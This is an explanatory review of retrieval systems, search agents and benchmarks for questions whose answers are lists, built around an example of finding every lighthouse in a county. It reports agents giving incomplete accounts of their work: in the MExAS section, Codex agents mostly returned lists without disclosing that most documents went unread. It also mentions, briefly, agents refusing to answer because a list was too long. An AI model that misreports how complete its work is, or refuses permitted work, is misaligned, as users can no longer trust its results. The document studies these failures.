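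The number of retrieved passages also limits recall. If k is 10 and each passage names one lighthouse, the list can include at most 10 of the 40, so recall cannot exceed 25% unless the model adds names from memory. A single passage that names all 40 would remove the limit. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) identified this problem when most tests still had one answer per question. Its 2,000 test and development questions, such as "What players were drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?", have 13 answers on average. The best system at the time had an F1 of 0.33, and models returned more than 80% of the correct answers for only 31% of the test questions.

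*MoNaCo* (2025) is a newer set of 1,315 complex questions that break down into many smaller ones. These include 8,549 list questions, or six to seven per complex question, and missing an answer to any of them could make the final answer wrong. The lists have 16.2 answers on average, but the median is 5. Ten retrieved passages with one answer each could therefore cover at least half of the lists completely, but they would miss many answers in the long lists that raise the average.

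*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) measured a real pipeline's recall on 3,357 queries, each with up to 20 correct answers among 325,505 Wikipedia entities. The best retriever's top 100 documents included 47.6% of the correct entities on average, and all of them for just 14% of queries. A second model then judged each document, which reduced recall to 36.8% and still left precision at only 16.5%. Retrieving 1,000 documents raised the retriever's recall to 75.7%, but would have given the second model ten times as many documents to judge.

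Xion and colleagues found that fetching more passages did not by itself improve answers to questions about long-tail entities. Each of those questions asked for a single fact, so once a system had the right passage, any others could only make its answer worse. Extra passages could help more with list questions, because each one may name another member of the list.

### Why similarity search misses obscure members

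Keyword retrievers such as BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, score a passage by the words it shares with the query. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Dense retrieval can match "lighthouse" with "beacon", which BM25 cannot, but its matches depend on what the network learned in training.

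Early dense retrievers did badly on rare names. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) asked questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR, a widely used dense retriever, had the answer in its top 20 passages for 49.7% of questions, against 72.0% for BM25. On a set of ordinary search questions, DPR led by 80.1% to 64.4%. DPR's accuracy dropped quickly as entities became rarer, while BM25's changed less. Training DPR on birthplace questions about other people raised its score on such questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. This suggests that the weakness came largely from how DPR was trained rather than from its use of embeddings.

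BM25 had an advantage in that test because the questions contained the rare name, whereas a list question asks for the names. A query for lighthouses in a county can match a page only through words like "lighthouse" and the county's name, and a page on an obscure lighthouse may use neither. On *QUEST*, whose queries also describe entities without naming them, BM25's top 100 results contained 19.7% of the correct entities, less than half as many as the best dense retriever found.

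Famous members can also crowd obscure ones out of the search results. If the county's ten famous lighthouses each have five passages that match the query well, those passages can fill the first 50 results. A system that reads only those 50 would find ten names, and merging duplicates afterwards would not add the other thirty lighthouses.

### Which sets of documents one embedding can return

A dense retriever represents the whole query with one embedding of fixed length, which limits the sets of documents it can return together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the length needed. Suppose that for any k of n documents, some query must score those k above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ, where γ is a fixed positive number. All embeddings have length one as geometric vectors, and d is how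 many numbers each contains. Then

number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof shows that two queries that return different sets must have embeddings at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives an upper limit on the number of balls, and so on the number of sets.

With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 52 numbers for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The formula gives 185 for sets of 40. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web search often uses fewer than 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out returning a separate page for each of the 40 lighthouses, although Weller and colleagues stress that real models need far more than the minimum.

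They also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 documents, each listing what one invented person likes. Its 1,000 queries take the form "Who likes X?" Each query has two correct answers, and together they cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. Embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall in their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. In a version with only those 46 people, replacing the liked things with synonyms lowered BM25's score by 89% and one embedding model's by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 documents at once.

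Embedding length is probably not the main reason for these failures. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers, 12 numbers per embedding were enough for the 46 documents, yet real models that use thousands failed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the length needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

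In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested on 20 datasets whether a single query embedding can retrieve all the documents relevant to a question. They left the document embeddings unchanged and calculated a good query embedding for each question from its known answers. These embeddings gave at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, while those that trained models produced for the same queries rarely gave more than 50%. On LIMIT, a Qwen model learned its training queries perfectly but had 6.8% recall on new ones, compared with 99.8% for a model that keeps a separate embedding for each word fragment. These results suggest that a suitable query embedding usually exists but models fail to produce it. The clearest exception was a dataset whose queries had a median of 529 relevant documents, so length may still matter for very long lists.

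### Conditions with "and", "or" and "not"

Many list questions combine conditions, as in "lighthouses in the county that are open to visitors but not on islands". Malaviya and colleagues built their queries by combining Wikipedia categories in this way. The table shows the F1 of their best system.

| Form of the query | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2004 German novels | 0.27 |
| A or B | Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America | 0.28 |
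| A but not B | Indian sport films that are not about cricket | 0.19 |
| A and B | 1991 novels set in Iceland | 0.09 |
| A and B, but not C | Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand | 0.12 |

Malaviya and colleagues warn against comparing the scores too closely because the query forms differ in the size of their answer sets. In a sample of false entries for "A and B", 83% met one condition but not the other, as if the system had treated "and" as "or". For "A and B, but not C", 68% had the excluded property.

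Newer retrievers have not solved the problem. Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, ran 13 retrieval methods on the same queries, and the best found only 42% of the correct entities in its top 100. LogiCol, a small model trained specifically on combined conditions, was one of the two methods that reached this level. The researchers then wrote 700 combined queries about the invented people in LIMIT, where general knowledge of a topic doesn't help. LogiCol's recall fell to 2%, while BM25 reached 84%. Much of LogiCol's success on Wikipedia probably came from finding documents on the right topic without checking every condition.

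A system can instead search for each condition separately and combine the resulting lists, but this compounds omissions. If two lists each have 80% recall and their omissions are independent, only 64% of the entities that satisfy both conditions appear on both lists. When a question excludes a category, an omission can also cause a false entry. For example, if the question asks for lighthouses that are open to visitors but not on islands, an open island lighthouse that is missing from the list of island lighthouses can wrongly stay in the answer.

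### Documents that models recognise but retrievers miss

Language models can often judge a document correctly once they have it. Degenhart and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion weights, all the correct documents for each query mixed with ten wrong ones. The model scored 0.89 on the Wikipedia queries and 0.97 on the queries about invented people, measured by nDCG, a ranking score that reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first. Ten wrong documents make an easy test, but the result suggests that finding the documents is harder than judging them.

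*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) made the test harder with queries about properties that the documents do not state. One task asks for conversations in which an AI system made a particular kind of mistake, even if neither side mentioned it. Another describes an exchange in a US congressional hearing without names or dates, and the system has to find it among 213,650 passages. The best retrieval method, in which GPT-5.2 searched four times, placed the right passage in its top ten for 18.5% of the queries. When GPT-5.2 ranked a pool of roughly 300 passages that included the right one, the figure was 95.7%. In the task on AI mistakes, no retrieval method placed more than 23% of the relevant conversations in its top 100, while GPT-5.2 placed 83% there when ranking a similar pool.

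The higher figures show that the queries were answerable, but they are not achievable in practice because the researchers added the correct documents to the pool. A page about a village might mention "the white tower whose lamp the vicar lit each evening" without calling it a lighthouse. A model that read the page would probably understand that the tower was a lighthouse, but a retriever might rank thousands of other pages higher.

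Training can improve retrieval. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes a retriever with 3 billion weights, trained partly on artificial queries of this kind. The retriever beat the best earlier retrieval methods on the four tasks it was tested on, and it narrowed but did not close the gap to the model that ranked the enriched pools.

### Extracting long lists from books and websites

Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, in *Recall Them All*, built L3X, a system that compiles lists whose members are scattered through long texts, such as all 57 friends of Harry Potter in the novels. They tested it on eleven books and book series totaling 16,000 pages, and on about 10 million web pages.

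L3X first searches for as many names as possible. It retrieves 500 passages, gives the best 40 to Llama 3.1 70B two at a time, and combines all the names the model extracts. It repeats the search with five wordings of the query. In the best version, it also uses the passages that produced the most names to look for similar ones. A second stage removes doubtful names by searching the text for evidence about each candidate and comparing it with the evidence for the highest-confidence candidates.

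On the books, the first stage of this version had 83.6% recall but only 13.7% precision. Its recall was close to the 88% limit set by the 500 passages, which didn't contain the other correct names. With the best filter in the second stage, the system could keep 49.7% of the correct names when at least half of its entries had to be right, and 36.5% when at least 80% had to be right. On the web pages, where the 500 passages contained only 65% of the correct names, it could keep 33.6% when at least half of its entries had to be right. That share ranged from 65% for companies' chief executives to 13% for their subsidiaries, which averaged 72 per company.

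Retrieval helped most on the Void Trilogy, a series of novels with little coverage on websites. The model's recall was 12% from memory and 82% after the first stage.

L3X lost the obscure names mainly in its second stage. For the harder relations, such as friends and opponents, the first stage found 92% of the frequently mentioned characters and 75% of the others. When half the entries kept had to be correct, a simple filter could keep 40.5% of the frequently mentioned characters but only 13.1% of the others. L3X had found most of the obscure names but could not reliably separate them from false ones. In the county, an obscure lighthouse mentioned in one vague sentence could be lost in the same way, even with a better retriever.

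### When fetched text leads to false entries

A model that receives passages can still produce names that are not in them. After the first stage of L3X's best version, 41% of the model's names did not occur in the book, compared with 55% when the model worked from memory. Singhania and colleagues accept this at first because some names from memory are correct, but it makes the second stage essential.

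Other false entries are real names from the passages that fail the condition. L3X sometimes listed Dumbledore, the headmaster, as one of Harry Potter's parents. Similarly, if a model extracts every lighthouse it reads about, its list for one county might include a lighthouse in the next county that was mentioned in a passage about a ferry trip. These errors become more likely as a system reads more passages that are only loosely related to the question. On *PopQA*, too, adding a retrieved paragraph turned some of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

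Asking the model to check each name can remove too many correct ones. When Singhania and colleagues gave the model supporting passages and asked whether each statement was correct, it rejected many valid names. Precision rose to 47%, but the share of correct names that the system could keep at 50% precision fell to 31.7%, compared with 49.7% for the best filters.

### Recent methods for rare facts

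*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves retrieval for rare facts by training a dense retriever on generated questions about obscure entities. It keeps only questions whose wording a second model can reconstruct from their embeddings, on the theory that these are easier to learn from. For the rarest entities in *PopQA*, the trained retriever had the answer in its top ten passages for 74.5% of questions, compared with 62.6% for BM25 and 52.3% for the same retriever before this training. Training on a random selection of the generated questions gave 66.8%, so both the extra training and the selection helped. For the most popular entities, larger dense retrievers still did better.

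Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, improved the query instead. A page may give someone's "alma mater" without using the phrase "educated at". Their system generates such paraphrases in advance and uses them to search, to summarise the retrieved passages and to guide the final answer. On rare facts, it raised the best model's accuracy by 40.6 percentage points over answering from memory, and beat two other retrieval systems by 16.0 and 13.8 points. It needs no extra training. The models tested were small and fairly old.

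The questions in both studies had one answer each, so the gains don't show how much more complete a list would be. L3X gives some evidence that rewording the query makes lists more complete. With one wording instead of five, its first-stage recall fell from 83.6% to 76.2%, although precision rose from 13.7% to 20.5%.

### Querying a database instead

If a database already records what the question asks about, a system can skip similarity search. Wikidata stores facts as statements with three parts, such as a lighthouse, the relation "located in" and a county. The system translates the question into a formal query for every lighthouse in that county. The database returns all the matches, and an obscure lighthouse is as easy to retrieve as a famous one. The database also handles "and", "or" and "not" exactly. Degenhart and colleagues used this method to produce the correct answers to their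 700 combined queries. They recorded who likes each thing, then intersected, merged or subtracted those sets.

A database query returns only the matches the database records, which may not be the full answer set. If the database includes 34 of the county's 40 lighthouses but gives the county for only 26, the query returns those 26 every time, for a recall of 65%. Missing data can also produce false entries. For example, a query for lighthouses that are not automated may return an automated one if nobody has recorded its automation. Malaviya and colleagues add that databases are expensive to maintain and can answer only questions that fit their fixed set of relations.

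The translation can also go wrong. Wikidata's "located in" covers buildings, cities and natural features. Amouyal and colleagues generated many of their questions from Wikidata and had to specify the type of thing wanted, because "What is located in Paris?" was too vague.

Where no suitable database exists, a model can build a table from the documents before anyone asks a question. It reads each document once and records the same details from each, such as a lighthouse's name, county and date. This takes a lot of computation for a large collection, but later queries can search every row instead of a fixed number of passages. Tchuindjo and colleagues used a similar process to create their test. A small GPT model read all 507,729 conversations and flagged 14,743 as containing AI mistakes. They consider it much easier to extract one defined property from each document than to search a whole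 collection for it.

The model has to record the right details, though. For a task on mathematics problems that share a proof technique, Tchuindjo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 describe each problem without knowing the queries. Searching these descriptions instead of the original problems raised nDCG from 0.10 to 0.14. Searching the descriptions used to build the test gave 0.28, which is an upper limit because those descriptions had helped determine the correct answers. A table of lighthouses with a column for the county would help someone find every lighthouse in a given county, but it would be little help in finding every lighthouse that a woman had kept.

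## Search agents and the decision to stop searching

A search agent chooses each search after reading the results of earlier ones. For example, if an agent listing a county's lighthouses finds a page that names their keepers, it can look up where each keeper worked. A system with one fixed query cannot do this. The agent must also decide when to stop, and it can stop with many lighthouses still missing because search results don't show when the list is complete.

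### How an agent builds a list

An agent looking for the county's lighthouses first makes a plan, perhaps to search separately for the north shore, the south shore and the islands. It then runs searches, opens promising pages, copies out names and merges those that refer to the same lighthouse. After that it either searches again or writes its answer. If the plan leaves out the river lighthouses, the later steps are unlikely to add them.

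Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, examined agents' logs and found failures at several steps. Some agents split a question into too few searches. Others gave up after one search failed, then answered from memory or from the little they had found. Agents also misread relevant pages, ran out of context space, or refused to answer because the list would be too long.

In an example from OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), an agent had to list the universities that were in all three of these rankings: the world's top 20, the top 10 in the United States and the top 10 for arts and humanities. The agent never searched specifically for the US ranking. It answered Harvard and Yale, and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford.

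Even with a good plan, a search agent must decide when to stop. Suppose each search finds each of the ten famous lighthouses with probability 0.6 and each of the thirty obscure ones with probability 0.1, independently of the other searches.

| Searches so far | Famous found | Obscure found | Still missing | Chance that the next search finds nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 0.4% |
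| 5 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 17.8 | 15% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 34% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 69% |

An agent that stops after the first search that finds no new names could easily miss ten or more lighthouses, nearly all of them obscure. Real searches often return the same pages as earlier ones, so they find no new names more often than the table shows.

### Filling in whole tables

Wong and colleagues built 200 questions from real users' queries, half in English and half in Chinese. The answer to each is a table with one row per entity. One such table lists every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, tour name, country, city and venue, and has 533 rows. The researchers dropped any question that a model could answer from memory or that a person finished in under ten minutes. On a sample of 100 questions, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted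 an average of 44 web pages per question.

The best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, filled in 5.1% of the tables without an error. A later conference version of *WideSearch* gives the best rate as 7%. Ten people, each working alone on two questions with any tools and as much time as they wanted, got 20% of the tables completely right.

Exact success is a harsh measure for tables this large. The English tables average 939 cells, and if each cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 39% of tables that size would be perfect. Scored cell by cell, the o3 team had an F1 of 0.57 and the people had 0.82. Recall was well below precision in every part of the test, so agents lost more points for omissions than for false information.

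Repeated attempts helped the model Kimi K2 get individual cells right much more than whole tables. When it tried each question 128 times, its best attempts had an average cell F1 of nearly 0.80, but it produced a perfect table at least once for fewer than 20% of the questions.

A cell score mixes missing entities with wrong details about entities the agent did find. Jeong (2026), in *Ko-WideSearch*, scored the two separately on 228 Korean tables about closed sets, such as the members of a dynasty or a league. The F1 was 0.93 for the members and 0.54 for complete rows, and neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap. A list of names may therefore be far better than a low table score suggests, at least for closed sets.

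Other questions identify the set only indirectly, so an agent must work out which set is meant before listing its members. A question might ask for the lighthouses in the county where a certain engineer was born, and an agent that picks the wrong county will get the whole list wrong. The DeepWideSearch test combines these two tasks and scores some intermediate results as well as the finished table. The intermediate scores could show whether an agent misidentified the set or listed it badly, but *WebSwarm* (2026) calls them "highly unreliable" and reports only the scores for finished tables.

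### Stopping early and padding the answer

DeepSearchQA's questions mainly require lists rather than wide tables, so its scores depend more directly on finding the members of each list. In results Gupta and colleagues published in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had the highest F1, 0.82, but only 66% of its answers were fully correct. The table breaks down three systems' answers by category. The column for incomplete answers is the total minus the other categories.

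| System | Fully correct | Incomplete | All members plus false entries | Nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% |

Gupta and colleagues describe two opposite failures. Some agents stop early, finding most of the members but missing the obscure ones. Others find every member and then keep adding names, either because they have not recognised that the search is complete or because they are hedging. In the lighthouse example, such an agent would list all 40 and then add a few from the next county. The two best systems produced incomplete lists only somewhat more often than padded ones, so making agents search longer could replace one failure with the other.

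GPT-5 Pro stopped searching on a question about airports after it found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data but reported that it could not open the file. Gemini Deep Research had the same problem but went on to other sources and got part of the answer. On another question, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists in a library's collection but did not remove those who had held a certain professorship, although the question required it to.

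Running an agent eight times per question also raised the share of fully correct answers from 67% to 86%. The 86% probably includes every question for which at least one of the eight lists was fully correct. If so, the user would still have to work out which list was correct.

### Newer models and larger search budgets

Scores on both tests rose quickly in 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA and that an earlier preview scored 94.4%. These are probably F1 scores, the test's main measure, so the share of perfect lists would be lower.

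OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, reports that Claude Opus 5 gave a complete list with no false entries for 77.0% of 745 DeepSearchQA questions in August 2026. In OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), the model with the best cell F1 (0.84) got 21% of 100 tables perfect, and another model got 22%. Those results are close to those of people working alone in the original WideSearch study, though that comparison is based on only 20 questions.

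The models in these runs received only excerpts from search results and could not open full pages, so agents with ordinary tools should do better. But the questions are public, so models may have memorised some answers. Developers have released new models since August.

OpenRouter varied how many turns of searching a model could take. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol with the same search provider on both tests.

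| Turns allowed | DeepSearchQA: perfect lists | WideSearch: perfect tables | WideSearch: cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 13% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 59.8% | 18% | 0.81 |
| 25 | 73.6% | 21% | 0.84 |

A larger budget added 28 points on lists but only 8 on tables, which fits Jeong's finding that extra searching does little to correct wrong details. The cost per question rose from $0.12 to $0.57 on DeepSearchQA. An agent that answers after one or two searches can therefore return a much less complete answer to save little money.

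### Searching a closed collection

On the web, nobody knows how many pages an agent should have read. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) removed this uncertainty by giving agents a folder of documents and no internet access, then asking them to find every document that met a condition. The agents searched for documents rather than entities, but researchers can see exactly what each agent read and what it missed.

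The ten tasks use folders of 4,676 to 290,956 documents, of which about 4 to 8% are correct answers. One task is to find medical papers that report a particular side effect, such as kidney injury. Others are to find clinical notes that contain a mistake, or court passages that cite a certain case whose name the researchers blanked out.

The three agents were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for letting models write code and work with files, and Claude Opus 5.5, which ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Each agent did every task ten times on random halves of the folder. For comparison, a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document in one such half. The costs below are for all ten tasks, and the fifth column gives the text each system processed as a multiple of the text in the folders.

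| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Text processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 64.4% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 43.5% | 80.8% | 54.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

The cheap model nearly matched the best recall at less than a tenth of the cost, but more than half the documents it returned were wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a stronger model check the cheap model's list, which would still cost much less than running Opus 5.5 on the whole folder.

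All three agents did much better when they only had to judge documents. With 100 documents per task, half of them correct answers, their F1 was between 92.9 and 94.0%. The gap of about 30 points overstates how much harder searching is, because high precision is easier to reach when half the documents are correct. A system that accepts 93% of correct documents and 7% of incorrect ones would have 93% precision on a half-and-half sample, but only 41% if 5% of the documents were correct.

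Recall does not depend on this proportion, so it is better evidence. It was about 93% on the small samples and 63 to 82% in the full task. Precision in the full task is probably higher than it looks. Another model reviewed 1,000 of the apparent false entries and attributed 58.5% to labeling errors in the original data.

### Filtering by rules or reading through sub-agents

The two Codex agents found a smaller share of the answers as the folders grew. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall fell from 80% on a tenth of each folder to 48% on the full folders, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 84% to 53%. Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84% to 81%.

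The difference comes from how the agents searched. The Codex agents read a small sample of documents, wrote a program with rules to pick out likely answers, and ran it on the rest. In the largest task, which asks for statements that contradict an accompanying passage, GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 of the 290,956 documents and wrote rules based on negation, numbers, actions and dates. It refined the rules over several rounds by looking at samples of the matches.

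By the end, the model had seen no part of 98.9% of the documents. Its rules still found 2,057 correct answers, 1,523 of them in documents it had never seen, but the folder contained 11,638, so recall was 18%.

Rules miss answers that lack the signs they check for. To find faulty programs, GPT-6.1 Sol ran each program on the sample inputs supplied with the problem. Of the 305 faulty programs, 221 passed those samples and failed only on hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of them. In a fact-checking task, GPT-6 Astra compared the words in each claim with those in the evidence. In one false claim, two reviewers' ratings were swapped, so all the words matched and the rule discarded it.

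The agents rarely overlooked an answer they had read. They returned 91% of the correct documents of which they had seen at least half the distinctive phrases. In three of the tasks, the Codex agents had seen no part of 84 to 98% of the answers they missed.

In 99 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 handed most of the reading to sub-agents, typically more than 50. Each sub-agent was a separate copy of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and received part of the folder. In the contradiction task, Opus 5.5 divided the documents into 179 batches and reached 80% recall.

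Combining the sub-agents' results caused many false entries. In that run, the sub-agents marked 5,161 documents as uncertain. Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of them and then included all 5,161, which helped lower precision to 55%. For the clinical notes, it told the sub-agents to expect a mistake in about half the notes, although only 3.8% contained one. The final list had 97% recall, but about half of its entries were wrong.

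Opus 5.5 also used rules on some tasks. For medical side effects, it selected papers by keyword, sent excerpts to sub-agents for rating, and kept the papers rated above a cutoff. In one run, 196 of the 232 answers it missed had passed the keyword filter but were rated below the cutoff. L3X, the system that extracts names from books, similarly found obscure characters and then filtered them out.

### What agents report when they stop

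Zhang and colleagues checked the last message of each of the 300 main runs for any acknowledgment that the search might be incomplete.

| Agent | Warned that answers might be missing | Mentioned only a limit of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of 200 Codex runs, the agent gave the user a list without indicating that it had left most of the folder unread. In one of the exceptions, the agent reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed." Agents in the other runs could have included a similar count, since they had access to the number of files and a record of what they had printed. The instructions asked only for a file of answers, so asking agents directly how much they had read might produce this information more often.

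A web agent cannot give such a count because it has no complete list of the pages that exist. For example, some drugs under development appear only in obscure or non-English sources, and an agent that searches in English may find no sign that it has missed them. Zhang and colleagues cite *Hunt Globally* (2026), a study of searches for such drugs, as one of the studies showing that web agents often stop early.

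Finding entities is easier than finding documents in one respect, because several documents may name the same entity. If an agent finds each relevant document with probability 0.63, about the recall of GPT-6.1 Sol, and its failures are independent, it has a 99% chance of finding a lighthouse that five documents mention. For a lighthouse that only one document mentions, the chance is 63%. The entities an agent misses will therefore be mostly obscure ones.

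### Dividing the search among several agents

List questions are easy to divide, since one agent can search the north shore while another searches the islands. Wong and colleagues ran the same models alone and in teams, where a lead agent split up the question and combined the results. The scores are cell F1 on *WideSearch*.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 in a team | Searches alone | Searches in a team |
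|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 62.2% | 8.2 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.6% | 57.3% | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 44.3% | 2.9 | 11.8 |

The teams scored 3 to 7 points higher than a single agent but ran two to four times as many searches. Some of the improvement may come from the extra searches rather than from dividing the work, and a single agent with the same number of searches might have scored as well.

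*SearchOS-V1* (2026) compared newer systems on the same questions. A single agent had 70.2% recall, and one that wrote a plan first had 72.9%. A-MapReduce, named after a standard way of splitting a computation among machines and combining the results, had 74.2%, and SearchOS had 79.7%. Precision was about 83 to 84% for all four, so the gains in recall did not come from adding more doubtful entries.

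Teams of agents did not always do better than a single agent. In a second test, GISA, A-MapReduce had an F1 of 57.4% on questions with list answers, while the single agent had 67.1% and SearchOS had 68.1%. SearchOS may do better because its agents share records of pending tasks, evidence, gaps and failed searches. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026) credits this sharing with reducing repeated unsuccessful searches.

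Merging results from several agents also involves a trade-off. Suppose four agents each search for all the lighthouses in a county. Each agent has a 0.9 probability of finding any given famous lighthouse and a 0.3 probability of finding any given obscure one. Each also adds six false names that no other agent gives.

| Result | Famous found | Obscure found | False entries | Precision | Recall | F1 |
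|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's list | 9 | 9 | 6 | 75% | 45% | 0.56 |
| Every name from the four lists | 10 | 23 | 24 | 58% | 82% | 0.68 |
| Names on at least two lists | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 51% | 0.68 |

Requiring two agents to agree removes every false entry, but it also removes more than half of the obscure lighthouses the team found. When only one agent lists a name, a lead agent that sees only the names cannot tell whether it is an obscure lighthouse or a false entry. It would have to check the sources for each of these names, which uses up some of the time saved by dividing the search.

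The example also assumes that the agents' successes and mistakes are independent. Agents that run the same model with the same search engine tend to miss the same lighthouses, so a real team would probably find fewer than 23 of the obscure ones. They may also make the same mistakes, and some false names would then appear on two lists and pass the check.

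## How reference lists are built and what their gaps do to scores

An evaluator needs a reference list to grade a system's list, and compiling one for an open set is about as hard as answering the question. The evaluator is likely to miss the same obscure entities that systems tend to miss, such as a little-known lighthouse. These gaps distort precision and recall, and can make a complete list score worse than an incomplete one.

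### Where reference lists come from

An official register is the safest source for a reference list because it defines the set. For *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on official and scholarly sources, and used Wikipedia only where a list was stable and well cited. Relying on such sources restricts the questions to closed sets.

Wikidata and Wikipedia's categories cover many more subjects. Researchers can also generate questions from them automatically, as Amouyal and colleagues did for many questions in *QAMPARI* and Malaviya and colleagues did for *QUEST*. But a category includes only pages that someone has written and tagged, so a lighthouse without a page can't be on the reference list.

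People can also research the answers themselves. For DeepSearchQA, three reviewers researched each question without seeing its author's answer. Gupta and colleagues then compared the answers, and if any differed, a final phase determined whether the author or reviewer had made a mistake or the question was flawed. If four people each had an independent 50% chance of finding each obscure lighthouse, their combined lists would miss only about two of the thirty. But people who use the same search engine and read the same website tend to miss the same lighthouses, so their answers agree and don't trigger the final phase.

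For *WideSearch*, Wong and colleagues had several annotators repeat the searches and check one another's tables. One annotator would not have been enough, since people working alone got only 20% of the tables fully right.

Jeong automated the compiling of reference lists for *Ko-WideSearch*. One agent writes a question and searches for the answers to compile a table. One such table lists the nine low-cost airlines flying in Korea as of June 2026. A second agent, given only the question, makes its own list, and the table passes only if the two lists agree closely enough. Jeong treats this agreement as a proxy for completeness, but it is probably weakest for obscure members, which both agents can easily overlook. A native speaker also checked a sample of the tables.

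In a closed collection, researchers can label every document. For *MExAS*, Zhang and colleagues reused ten labeled document sets and created some of the answers themselves. In one task, each court decision comes with a short statement of the precedent it cites, and the researchers gave 4.2% of the decisions a wrong statement. They kept only statements that were correct for exactly one decision, so a swapped statement was unlikely to be right by accident. The reused labels are only as reliable as the annotators who assigned them.

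Published tests also contain errors. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of tasks for search agents, reports that an audit of existing test questions found wrong totals and answers based on incomplete sets.

### Why databases have gaps

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, the survey by Simon Razniewski and colleagues, gives four main reasons why databases lack true statements:

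- The sources that people build them from are incomplete.
- Some documents are out of reach, such as printed ones and web pages that no other page links to.
- Software overlooks statements when it reads text. The best models at the time found about 75% of them on one popular test.
- Editors have limited time, which matters most for obscure subjects.

The survey gives no example of a real gap because readers had filled every gap its authors named in earlier papers. Most gaps about obscure lighthouses never get such attention.

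The survey uses a small invented database about Marie Curie. It records two of her awards, so if she won 37 in total, its recall for awards is 5.4%. The database omits both a false statement, that she was an Australian citizen, and a true one, that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nothing in the database shows which of the two is true. An evaluator who marks every name missing from a database as false makes the closed-world assumption, whether or not the database is complete.

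A compromise is to assume that if a database has at least one value for a property, it has all of them. This works well for birthplaces but not for a county's lighthouses, because a single recorded lighthouse would be taken to mean that the county has no others.

Researchers have also tried to predict where a database is complete by combining several signals, such as whether the number of values has stopped changing. According to the survey, this worked well for nine of ten properties (F1 of 0.90 or more), but not for a person's spouses. One of the signals is popularity, measured by the length of the subject's Wikipedia page. Popular subjects usually had complete entries, but many less popular ones did too, so a short page is weak evidence that an entry is incomplete.

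A published total can show how complete a database is. If a reliable source gives the number of lighthouses as 40 and the database has 30 of them, the database's recall is 75%, although the total doesn't show which ten are missing.

### Grading the lighthouses against an incomplete list

Suppose the reference list has all ten famous lighthouses but only 20 of the 30 obscure ones. The system from the first example lists 24 names, including the ten famous lighthouses, eight obscure ones and six false entries. Five of the eight obscure ones are on the reference list, about what one would expect by chance, so the evaluator counts 15 correct entries instead of 18. Measured precision is 15/24, or 62.5%, instead of the true 75%, and measured recall is 15/30, or 50%, instead of the true 45%.

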